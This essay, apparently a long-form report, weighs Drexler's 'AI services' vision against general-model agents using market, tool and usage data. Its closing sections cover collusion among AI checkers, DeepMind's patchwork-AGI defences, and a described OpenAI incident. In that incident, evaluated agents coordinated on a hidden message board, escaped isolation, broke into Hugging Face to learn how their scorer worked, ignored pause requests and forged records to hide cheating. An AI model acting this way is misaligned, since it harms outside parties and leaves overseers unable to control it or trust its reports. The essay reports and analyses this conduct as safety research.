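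Stronger models have appeared since, and a company would let them use tools. *OR-License* (2026) is a newer test of AI agents on a wider range of planning problems. The best agent, which used Grok 4.6, produced a valid solution 88.4% of the time. When agents succeeded, their solutions averaged between 97% and 101% of the human expert's quality, depending on the model. With failures counted as zero, the best overall score was 86.6%, against 100% for the expert. Better reliability would close most of that gap, but a delivery company can't ignore failures in about one case in nine when existing software produces valid plans every morning.

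General models may contribute more by writing specialist software. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Late Autumn*, gave AI coding agents an existing program that assigns tasks to warehouse robots and plans their paths. The agents adapted it to a simulated copy of one real warehouse floor with 100 robots. They could change the planning method but not the floor or the scoring. In six attempts with different models and instructions, the agents increased completed tasks by 22% to 60%, and the gains persisted on new sequences of orders.

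About two-thirds of the floor was corridors only one robot wide. In three of the attempts, the agents independently found that robots were entering corridors while others were trying to leave, so they gave priority to the robot coming out. This rule helps in many warehouses. On another layout, the adapted programs kept 57% to 91% of their gain. When most orders were outgoing, however, the gains nearly vanished, and two of the programs did worse than the original.

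Some of the improvement came from extra computation, since the original program used less than 1% of its allowed time. Human reviewers also found that one program could take nearly two seconds to produce a plan due within one second. The researchers, some of whom work for the warehouse automation company Symbotic, haven't yet tested the programs on physical robots.

In similar work on delivery routes, *Automated Large-scale CVRP Solver Design via LLM-assisted Flexible MCTS* (2026) presents routing programs that beat a leading hybrid genetic search on standard problems, although the language model started from a structure designed by human experts. In *Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (2026), the finished routing programs run without further help from a language model. This is close to Drexler's service that builds new services, since the general model does its work once and the customer then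 runs a small, fast, specialized program every day.

### Different tasks or separate firms?

Some of the division would probably remain under a single owner. Amazon controls entire warehouses and still needs different methods for predicting movement and adjusting local settings. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) explains that solving a robot fleet's schedules and routes as one problem is practical only for fairly small cases, so larger systems may alternate between the two. This supports Drexler's expectation of separate services, but the obstacle is computation, and better methods could reduce it.

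Contracts explain much of the remaining separation between services. When the Phoenix cars left Uber's app, Waymo took over their booking, matching and pricing, though these remained separate tasks. Waymo can do the same in Austin and Atlanta without a breakthrough in AI. Company ownership also limits which data can be used for training. Amazon could train DeepFleet across many sites because it owns their records, whereas a model for the whole industry would need rival companies to share theirs.

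Hanson's "make or buy" question roughly fits Waymo's choices. Waymo is taking back the app, which affects every passenger and gives it direct information about demand, but it often pays others to clean and charge the cars. A clean car is easier to specify in a contract than a good experience, though complaints about Uber's cleaning show that even cleanliness can be hard to enforce.

These changes in suppliers are poor evidence that one AI model will take over the work. Waymo could own every depot and still use one program to match passengers with cars, another to drive, and people to vacuum the seats. Shah's view would have stronger support if a company trained matching, positioning and driving together and got better results than with separate programs. Neither Waymo nor Uber has reported doing this.

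## How AI is bought and used

There are few robotaxi companies, and each has its own reasons for working alone or with partners. Records of AI purchases and use cover far more decisions, but most concern language models, so they contain little about specialist models that organisations build and run themselves. A company that reads its invoices with a small model on its own server, for example, doesn't appear in them.

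### How many models a firm uses

Companies usually rent a language model through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to the model and receive its reply. They pay by the *token*, which is a word or part of one. OpenRouter's marketplace lets developers use hundreds of models through a single connection, which makes it easy to divide work among several of them.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter's public data with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. During 2025 the number of models on OpenRouter grew from about 250 to about 650. No model led in all twelve kinds of use studied. Programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used cheaper and much less capable ones.

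Individual firms, however, spread their work very little. In any given month, more than half used only one model. The share that used several rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still used one model for more than 90% of their work. The concentration index can also be calculated for a single firm. A firm that uses one model for 90% of its work and another for 10% has an index of 0.82, equivalent to splitting its work equally among about 1.2 models.

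A market can therefore contain many models even if hardly any customers combine them. If ten firms of equal size each rely on a different model, the market's concentration index is 0.1 but each firm's is 1. For Drexler's theory to hold, different models would have to do different parts of the work within a firm, and Demirer and colleagues found little of that. They think most firms with several models are experimenting.

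Both samples have gaps. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that make apps, and its data leave out everyone who buys directly from an AI lab. Azure's customers are probably more established, but Azure did not sell Anthropic's or Google's models during the study. A firm that used an OpenAI model on Azure and an Anthropic model through Amazon would have appeared to use only one model, so the true share of firms using several models is probably higher.

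Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% of their companies used five or more models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users of chat assistants, who had used an average of 2.83 services each, though they knew more about technology than most people. In both surveys, a model that someone opened twice counts as much as one that runs all day. Among the 45 Claude users in the second survey, those who used more models tended to be less satisfied with Claude, which suggests that some were looking for a replacement rather than matching models to tasks.

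*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and advised developers to use several models and pick the best for each job. All five researchers worked for OpenRouter or Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter takes a percentage of what its customers spend, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenRouter, so both gain if developers believe they need many models. The token counts are more trustworthy than the advice because OpenRouter publishes usage rankings that outsiders can check.

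Some routing also happens out of customers' sight. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began automatically routing requests to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. A customer who buys one assistant may therefore use several models. This is close to Drexler's idea of a single interface over many services, but one laboratory still supplies all the models.

Customers move to new models quickly. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them existed that February. xAI built one of the ten, Grok Code Fast 1, mainly for writing code, and it took the lead in programming from Anthropic's general models. It is the best example in these data of a specialist model winning customers from general ones.

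Customers tend to keep using older models after new ones are released. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that customers of hosted models that anyone can download kept using old versions alongside new ones. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped customers by the month they first used a model and found that about 40% of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than in later groups. A developer who has tested an app with one model has to test it again before switching, so maintaining a dozen models takes a lot of work.

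### Agents and their tools

A firm that uses one model may still give it many tools. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to other software. A small program called an MCP server offers an agent one or more tools, such as reading a calendar or sending a payment. Without a common format, ten agents and 1,000 tools could need 10,000 separate connections. With one, each agent and each tool needs only its own adapter, for a total of 1,010. This lowers the cost of links, which was a major factor in the earlier cost model's comparison of specialists with a general model.

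In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied which tools developers had published by February 2026. Stein collected 73,338 possible MCP servers, mostly from GitHub, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard those that weren't real. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude then labelled each server by the environment it gives an agent access to. A tool that only searches Ticketmaster is narrow-purpose, while one that controls a web browser or runs any code is general-purpose.

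Of the published tools, 85.7% were narrow and 14.3% were general, but developers downloaded the general ones disproportionately often. General tools' share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% in 16 months, while their share of available servers hardly changed.

The labels are rough. Six experts each checked 100 servers and agreed with Claude 72% of the time. Stein also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.3, which measures agreement after allowing for luck:

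κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, then 72% gives (0.72 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.3, meaning the labellers closed 30% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Labelling errors distort the count of the rarer type more. Suppose 10 of every 100 tools are general and the labeller is wrong about a tenth of each kind. The labeller will then call 18 tools general, 9 of which are narrow. Errors of that size would still leave narrow tools in a large majority, but the exact percentages might be wrong.

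The download figures also have weaknesses. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, which count installations, not use. A program that reinstalls a tool every morning adds 30 downloads a month. A tool that an agent calls a thousand times a day may add only one. The records also miss tools that run on someone else's computers. Software and IT servers make up 90% of these downloads but about 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, so the sample leans towards programmers. Stein warns that the sample may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

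The 177,436 tools are also not all AI services in Drexler's sense, because many contain no AI. These look up a record or change a file, and the intelligence is in the model that calls them.

Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dinner with a client to Thursday. The agent checks two calendars, searches for a restaurant, books a table and writes to the guests, using a different narrow tool for each step. Drexler could point out that every action went through a bounded program that somebody can test, replace or switch off. Ngo could answer that one general model understood the request, chose the tools and found another restaurant when the favourite was full. Both would be right, because Drexler would be describing the tools and Ngo the model that planned their use. Giving the agent thousands more narrow tools therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement.

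The growth of general tools fits Drexler's account less well. An agent that can use a browser can book a table on the restaurant's own website, as a person would, without a special tool. In Stein's data, 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers were of servers that let an agent take action, while agents mostly used narrow tools to read data. But narrow tools are also becoming easier to make. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Coding agents that write tools for other agents are quite close to the service Drexler describes that builds new services.

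### General assistants and bounded agents

The AI Agent Index is a public catalogue of agents compiled by academic researchers. According to Stein, its earlier edition covered 67 agents, of which 74.6% specialised in software engineering or computer use. This figure is weak evidence of a market of specialists, because computer use is a very general skill, useful in almost any office job. The 2025 edition examines 30 prominent agents in more detail. They include chat assistants, browser agents and products for particular business processes, and most depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

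General-purpose agents are now ordinary consumer products. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the commercial assistants Muse and Gemini Spark and the open-source OpenClaw and Hermes. Users can ask these agents for help with anything from online accounts to travel plans. In 2019 Drexler expected a collection of services behind one interface to provide this range of help. These products call on many tools, but a language model chooses each step.

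Companies that run agents for their customers often want more limited agents. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, contrast assistants like OpenClaw with an airline's support agent, which can look up and refund tickets but can't search the internet or run code. They suggest that an individual may accept some personal risk from an assistant, whereas a company can suffer serious harm from a single leaked account or forbidden payment. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited how long they ran without human intervention, typically to ten steps at most. The airline's agent and the personal assistant may still run on the same model.

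Usage studies show how much the mix of tasks depends on the product. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that more than 70% of messages on its consumer plans in mid-2025 were unrelated to work. Practical advice, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming only about 4% of messages. Stein compiles figures from several other studies, including Anthropic's for November 2025. The table gives the percentage of activity in four kinds of work.

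| Service and what the study counts | Computing and mathematics | Education | Arts and entertainment | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat product, by use | 36.0 | 16.2 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| Claude's API, by use | 51.7 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 15.1 |
| OpenRouter, by tokens | 58.0 | 3.0 | 21.5 | 3.0 |
| Perplexity's browser agent Comet, by queries | 30.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Agent tools, by downloads | 92.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

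The rows use different units, so small gaps between them mean little. The two Claude rows are the most informative because both cover the same family of models. In the chat product, people use these models for schoolwork and stories as well as code. Developers who build on the API use them more for programming and office work, and much less for teaching. The same general models therefore support a broad product and many narrower ones.

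OpenAI and Anthropic are studying their own customers using categories they chose, and outsiders cannot check the conversations because they are private. Neither study covers people who use another company's product. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of data on companies, warns that different measures of AI can lead to different conclusions. Treating ChatGPT's consumer traffic or MCP downloads as the whole market would give a very distorted picture of what AI is used for.

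### How concentrated the suppliers are

Few suppliers publish the figures needed to calculate market shares. But Aubakirova and colleagues report how many tokens OpenRouter processed from November 2024 to November 2025 for the ten largest developers of *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

| Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 | 42.5% |
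| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5.59 | 16.5% |
| Meta | 3.96 | 11.7% |
| Mistral AI | 2.92 | 8.6% |
| OpenAI | 1.65 | 4.9% |
| MiniMax | 1.26 | 3.7% |
| Z.ai | 1.18 | 3.5% |
| TNG | 1.13 | 3.3% |
| Moonshot AI | 0.92 | 2.7% |
| Google | 0.82 | 2.4% |

The concentration index for these ten developers is about 0.24, roughly what four developers of equal size would produce. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 0.18. DeepSeek alone accounts for about three-quarters of the index. TNG, a German consultancy, assembled its popular models from DeepSeek's, and counting the two as one supplier raises the index to about 0.27.

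The total for the year doesn't show how quickly shares changed. Two DeepSeek models had more than half of open-weight traffic at the start, but by late 2025 no model had more than a quarter. The table also leaves out closed models, which handled most of OpenRouter's traffic. According to Demirer and colleagues, Anthropic's share of all tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, when the index for all developers must have been at least 0.25. Google later overtook Anthropic, and xAI then took a large share from both.

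Token counts also overstate how much cheap models contribute to suppliers' income. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability. If open-weight models process 30% of tokens at a tenth of the price, they account for only about 4% of spending.

Revenue figures are less reliable. The press mostly reports unaudited, annualised figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. An annualised figure is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a company that took in $5 billion last month can report $60 billion even if it took in $20 billion over the past year. The two companies may also count sales through cloud providers differently. The figures also can't be used to calculate market shares, because Google doesn't report Gemini's revenue separately.

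Technical leadership is easier to track than revenue. Demirer and colleagues recorded which model had the highest combined benchmark score over time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year, but other laboratories began to take the lead around April 2024, and it has changed hands more often since. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Most customers don't switch to the new leader each time, so a supplier can lose the technical lead and still keep much of its business. In December 2025, about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7.

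The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) describes much the same mixture. It calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic", but the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Supply is more concentrated further upstream. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips used to train and run most models. That share alone puts the index for those chips at 0.81 or more. The eight developers are less independent than they look if most of them depend on Nvidia for chips.

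Investors publish many of the other figures. Menlo Ventures estimated that companies' spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and benefits if the market looks large. Its estimate may still be right, but figures from people with less at stake are preferable. Demirer and colleagues also have some stake in the market, since two of them work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, although their main finding about firms' use of models does little to promote a marketplace that sells hundreds of them.

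### Why buyers combine or divide their purchases

A general supplier can spread the cost of training over all its customers, as the earlier cost model assumed. Buyers also save by dealing with one company, because their staff learn one assistant, their lawyers read one contract, and their security team approves one connection. Suppose a company would spend $20,000 in staff time to approve a new supplier whose specialist model would save it $15,000 a year. Recovering that cost would take 16 months. According to the OECD, a model usually stays among the best for its price for only a few months, so several better general models would probably appear before then, and some might do the specialist's job just as well.

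Suppliers that work at several levels can strengthen this preference. The OECD points out that firms that own cloud services, models and office software can bundle them and make it harder for customers to leave. Cybersecurity worries could have a similar effect if buyers decide to get their agents and their protection from the same large company.

Private data are a stronger reason to expect narrow products than to expect specialist models. An insurer with twenty years of claims can train a model on records that no AI laboratory has, but it could also give a general model the relevant records each time it handles a claim, without training anything. Either way, the insurer can build a product that companies without those records can't copy.

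Regulation favours narrow products more directly. Medical regulators approve software for a stated use, and a maker can test whether its program finds tumours on mammograms. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether an assistant is safe for anything a doctor might ask. Liability also favours narrow products, because a company can more easily insure a refund agent with a spending limit than one that can do whatever its tools allow. The law is still unsettled, and *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025), a paper for the OECD, lists the attribution of liability and the effects of agents among the questions that need more research.

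As agents spread, cost may lead firms to use more specialized models. An agent that plans, calls tools and checks its work uses many more tokens than a chatbot that answers once. If the price of a token falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before. That gives a firm good reason to send routine steps to a small model and keep the expensive one for planning. Firms' use of models should then become less concentrated than it was in mid-2025, when the Azure data end.

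Buyers also fear depending on a company that could raise its prices or keep its best model for favoured partners. An open-weight model offers some protection, because many firms can host it. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter were available from at least ten hosts each, while most closed models came from only one. Some hosts run the same model more than five times as fast as others, but a customer can switch hosts without changing models.

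The open-weight models that offer this protection are about four months behind closed ones, by Epoch AI's estimate, and far cheaper. Even so, Demirer and colleagues found that their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose to about 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December, as customers took up new closed models from xAI. They suggest that the benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers want a familiar brand, privacy assurances and customer support. Fear of dependence is evidently real, but it hasn't kept most of these developers from using closed models, even at ten times the price.

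## Whether narrow tasks keep AI systems within bounds

Companies limit their agents mostly to prevent leaked accounts and forbidden payments. Drexler thought narrow tasks would also protect people from the much larger danger of an AI that tries to gain power over them. He argued that a bounded task gives an AI no reason to seek power, and that separate systems can check each other's work and would find it hard to collude against their users.

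### Why a bounded task might be safer

Many researchers fear that an advanced AI would seek power whatever its goal, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch the system off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this tendency *instrumental convergence*. Even a modest goal could produce it. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, in about 1990, that a machine meant only to play the best possible chess could turn everything within its reach into chess-playing hardware.

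Drexler answered that this reasoning applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and more intelligence wouldn't change that. Acquiring more computers next year wouldn't help with that sentence. He added that optimising a system heavily for one task tends to remove abilities the task doesn't need, much as a racing car has no room for a busload of passengers.

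This depends on how developers score the system. Drexler wanted training to count resources and unintended effects as costs. A simple version of such a score is

S = pV − R − E

where p is the chance of completing the task, V is the value of completing it, R is the cost of extra resources and E is the cost of side effects. Suppose V is 100 and a system succeeds 60% of the time by ordinary means. If it took over some other computers, it would succeed 62% of the time, with R at 1 and E at 5. Ordinary means score 60 and the takeover scores 56, so training discourages the takeover. If the developers leave out R and E, the takeover wins by 62 to 60. The task is equally narrow in both cases.

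### Separate systems as checks

Drexler also denied that a collection of services would behave like one large agent. A customer can put the same question to competing services, and can have some systems propose answers and others criticize them. A fixed program that keeps no memory between questions can't bargain with another program or return a favour.

Having several AI critics check an answer helps only if they don't all fail together. Suppose each of five critics has a 20% chance of missing a deceptive answer. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all run on one model, the chance could be close to 20%.

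Drexler recognised this problem and listed similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. The others are a small number of participants, a scheme that works even if some refuse to join, repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and common knowledge of these circumstances. He expected developers to avoid most of these conditions for practical reasons, since a varied group of proposers and critics gives better answers. Firms' purchases give that forecast little support so far, because most firms do nearly all their work with one model.

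### Risks that services leave open

Drexler writes that services would bring "ample risks" of their own. People could use them to do deliberate harm, or to build addictive products that their victims welcome. In one of his examples, someone gives a system access to the internet and trains it to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system might bet on a fall in share prices, then spread false news or crash a power grid to cause one.

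Drexler also expected some groups of services to routinely interact badly. The driverless cars that overwhelmed their support staff in San Francisco were a mild case. More seriously, linked services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. He had no method for ruling this out and called for further study.

Ngo doubted that even a single powerful service would be safe. He asked what a service would do if it could seize far more resources to complete its bounded task. Shah replied that it would take them, but the hope was that no service could seize and use very much before its time ran out. Safety would then depend on how much a system can do in an hour or a day, which grows as systems become faster and more capable.

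Dai pointed out that a bounded service can produce an unbounded plan. A planner given one hour to work out how to cure cancer could produce a plan that runs for years and includes deceiving anyone likely to interfere. Shah agreed, but he thought the danger would be easier to handle in a written plan, which people or other services can inspect before anyone carries it out, though he found it hard to say exactly why. He also observed that separate services give people more places to monitor, because people can record which service calls which and limit the information each one receives.

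Dai's other objection would hold even if every service stayed within its task. A service that designs dangerous technology may need only narrow technical skill, while one that judges how a new technology will disrupt society needs broad reasoning and has few past cases to learn from. The risky services could therefore arrive first. Shah was more hopeful that developers could build protective services as well, but he had no detailed account of how they would work. Nobody can determine in advance which services will arrive first, so a world of services isn't safe by default.

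### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general ability may first appear in a network of limited agents, none of which has it alone. They call such a network a *patchwork AGI*. Drexler had left this possibility for further study, and they name his theory as a forerunner.

A group of narrow AI agents can, for example, produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. With enough agents and a common format for exchanging work, a network might eventually cover most of what people can do. People could supply the few skills it lacked, perhaps without knowing what the whole network was doing.

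A network of narrow agents could become generally capable slowly, as the agents gain skills, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better way of assigning tasks. The change might go unnoticed at first, because developers usually test one agent at a time. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that regularly solve problems beyond any single member in many fields, and for groups of agents that exchange a lot of information and stay together. Monitoring these interactions is much more work than testing each agent, since 1,000 agents form 499,500 possible pairs.

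They propose four layers of defence:

- **Market rules.** Agents would trade services inside a controlled environment, with identities tied to legal owners, deposits they lose if they cause harm, and automatic halts when activity surges.
- **Standards for each agent.** An agent would have to resist manipulation and stop when told to before it could join.
- **Monitoring.** Human overseers, helped by software, would watch the network and investigate failures.
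- **Outside regulation.** Law and insurance would make someone responsible for what a group of agents does.

The team acknowledges several difficulties. Agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, so every useful connection is also a possible way out of the controlled environment. People can't check millions of transactions by hand. Whoever runs the central controls could abuse them, and a powerful network might capture them. The layers also protect well only if they fail for different reasons, the same condition that applies to Drexler's critics.

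The paper presents no experiment and acknowledges that many of the measures don't yet exist in a usable form. It also doesn't establish that a network will reach general ability before a single model does. It argues on economic grounds that cheap specialists will take most of the work, but buyers have so far given much of it to general models.

Tomašev and colleagues also say it helps that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. Drexler lists this similarity as something that makes collusion easier. The two claims are compatible, because copies coordinate well and that can be good or bad depending on what they are coordinating to do.

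### The agents at OpenAI

Seven months later, OpenAI was testing how well several of its general models could hack. Each agent had to break into one piece of software and retrieve a short piece of text as proof. In most cases, OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents found ways to communicate, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

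OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

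Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required text without doing the work, but they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the text and reject it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the text.

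The assignment was narrow, with one program to break into and one answer to find, but the agents still went outside its bounds. As in Minsky's chess example, a small goal led to a very large project. OpenAI's review of an earlier training run suggests one reason. Agents in that run had increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training had reinforced this behavior. In terms of the score above, the training didn't penalize E enough.

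Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then took part anyway. One hesitated until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Others stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might help the group. This is close to the behaviour that Drexler thought bounded tasks would make pointless. It is weaker evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake, since most of the cheating was aimed at passing the test. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

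### How they came to cooperate

Nobody appointed a leader, but one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone, which supports the DeepMind team's view that testers have to judge the network as well as its members.

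The group was still not a patchwork AGI, because its members had much the same skills and gained mostly from their numbers and from sharing what they found. They also interfered with each other's work, and some ignored requests to pause.

Drexler's list of conditions for collusion fits the incident quite well.

| Condition that makes collusion easier | Present in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Few participants | No, about 1,200 |
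| The scheme works even if some refuse | Yes, agents could carry on without the others |
| Similar participants | Yes, mostly copies of one model |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Yes, through the message board |
| Common knowledge of the circumstances | Largely, because agents shared what they learned |

The number of participants was the only factor that should have made collusion harder, and it mattered little because the scheme didn't need every agent to take part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to a single internal model. Drexler seems to have been right about what makes collusion easy, but too confident that developers would avoid it.

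The incident doesn't test his main proposal, however. OpenAI hadn't set any of these agents to criticise the others, and they were general models with strong hacking skills, not the differentiated services he described. A program that can only translate could not have joined the attack, whatever its training rewarded. But many of today's narrow products, like the translation app, are general models with narrow instructions, so their abilities extend beyond their task.

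### Who was watching

The incident also shows the limits of Shah's point about monitoring, because OpenAI had places to monitor but nobody put together what different teams had seen. Agents began leaving messages for each other during training on 12 May, and OpenAI says one of its teams noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access later that month. The people who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how much this mattered. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and agents rebuilt it within days. A security alert led OpenAI to the wider problem on 19 July, about a week after the main attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

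OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected that the activity was unsafe. This is plausible because OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test, but the company made the claim after the event and about its own systems.

The outside investigation also has gaps. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, covered little more than the week of the attack, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. About 7% of the records they examined contained false entries that agents had made while testing ways to hide their cheating. These entries were small and easy to spot, but a monitor that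 relies on an agent's own record may miss less obvious ones.

OpenAI has since promised stricter isolation, less internet access and much more computing power for monitoring its agents' reasoning. The first two measures limit what an agent can reach, whatever its task, much as a short list of tools limits the airline's support agent.
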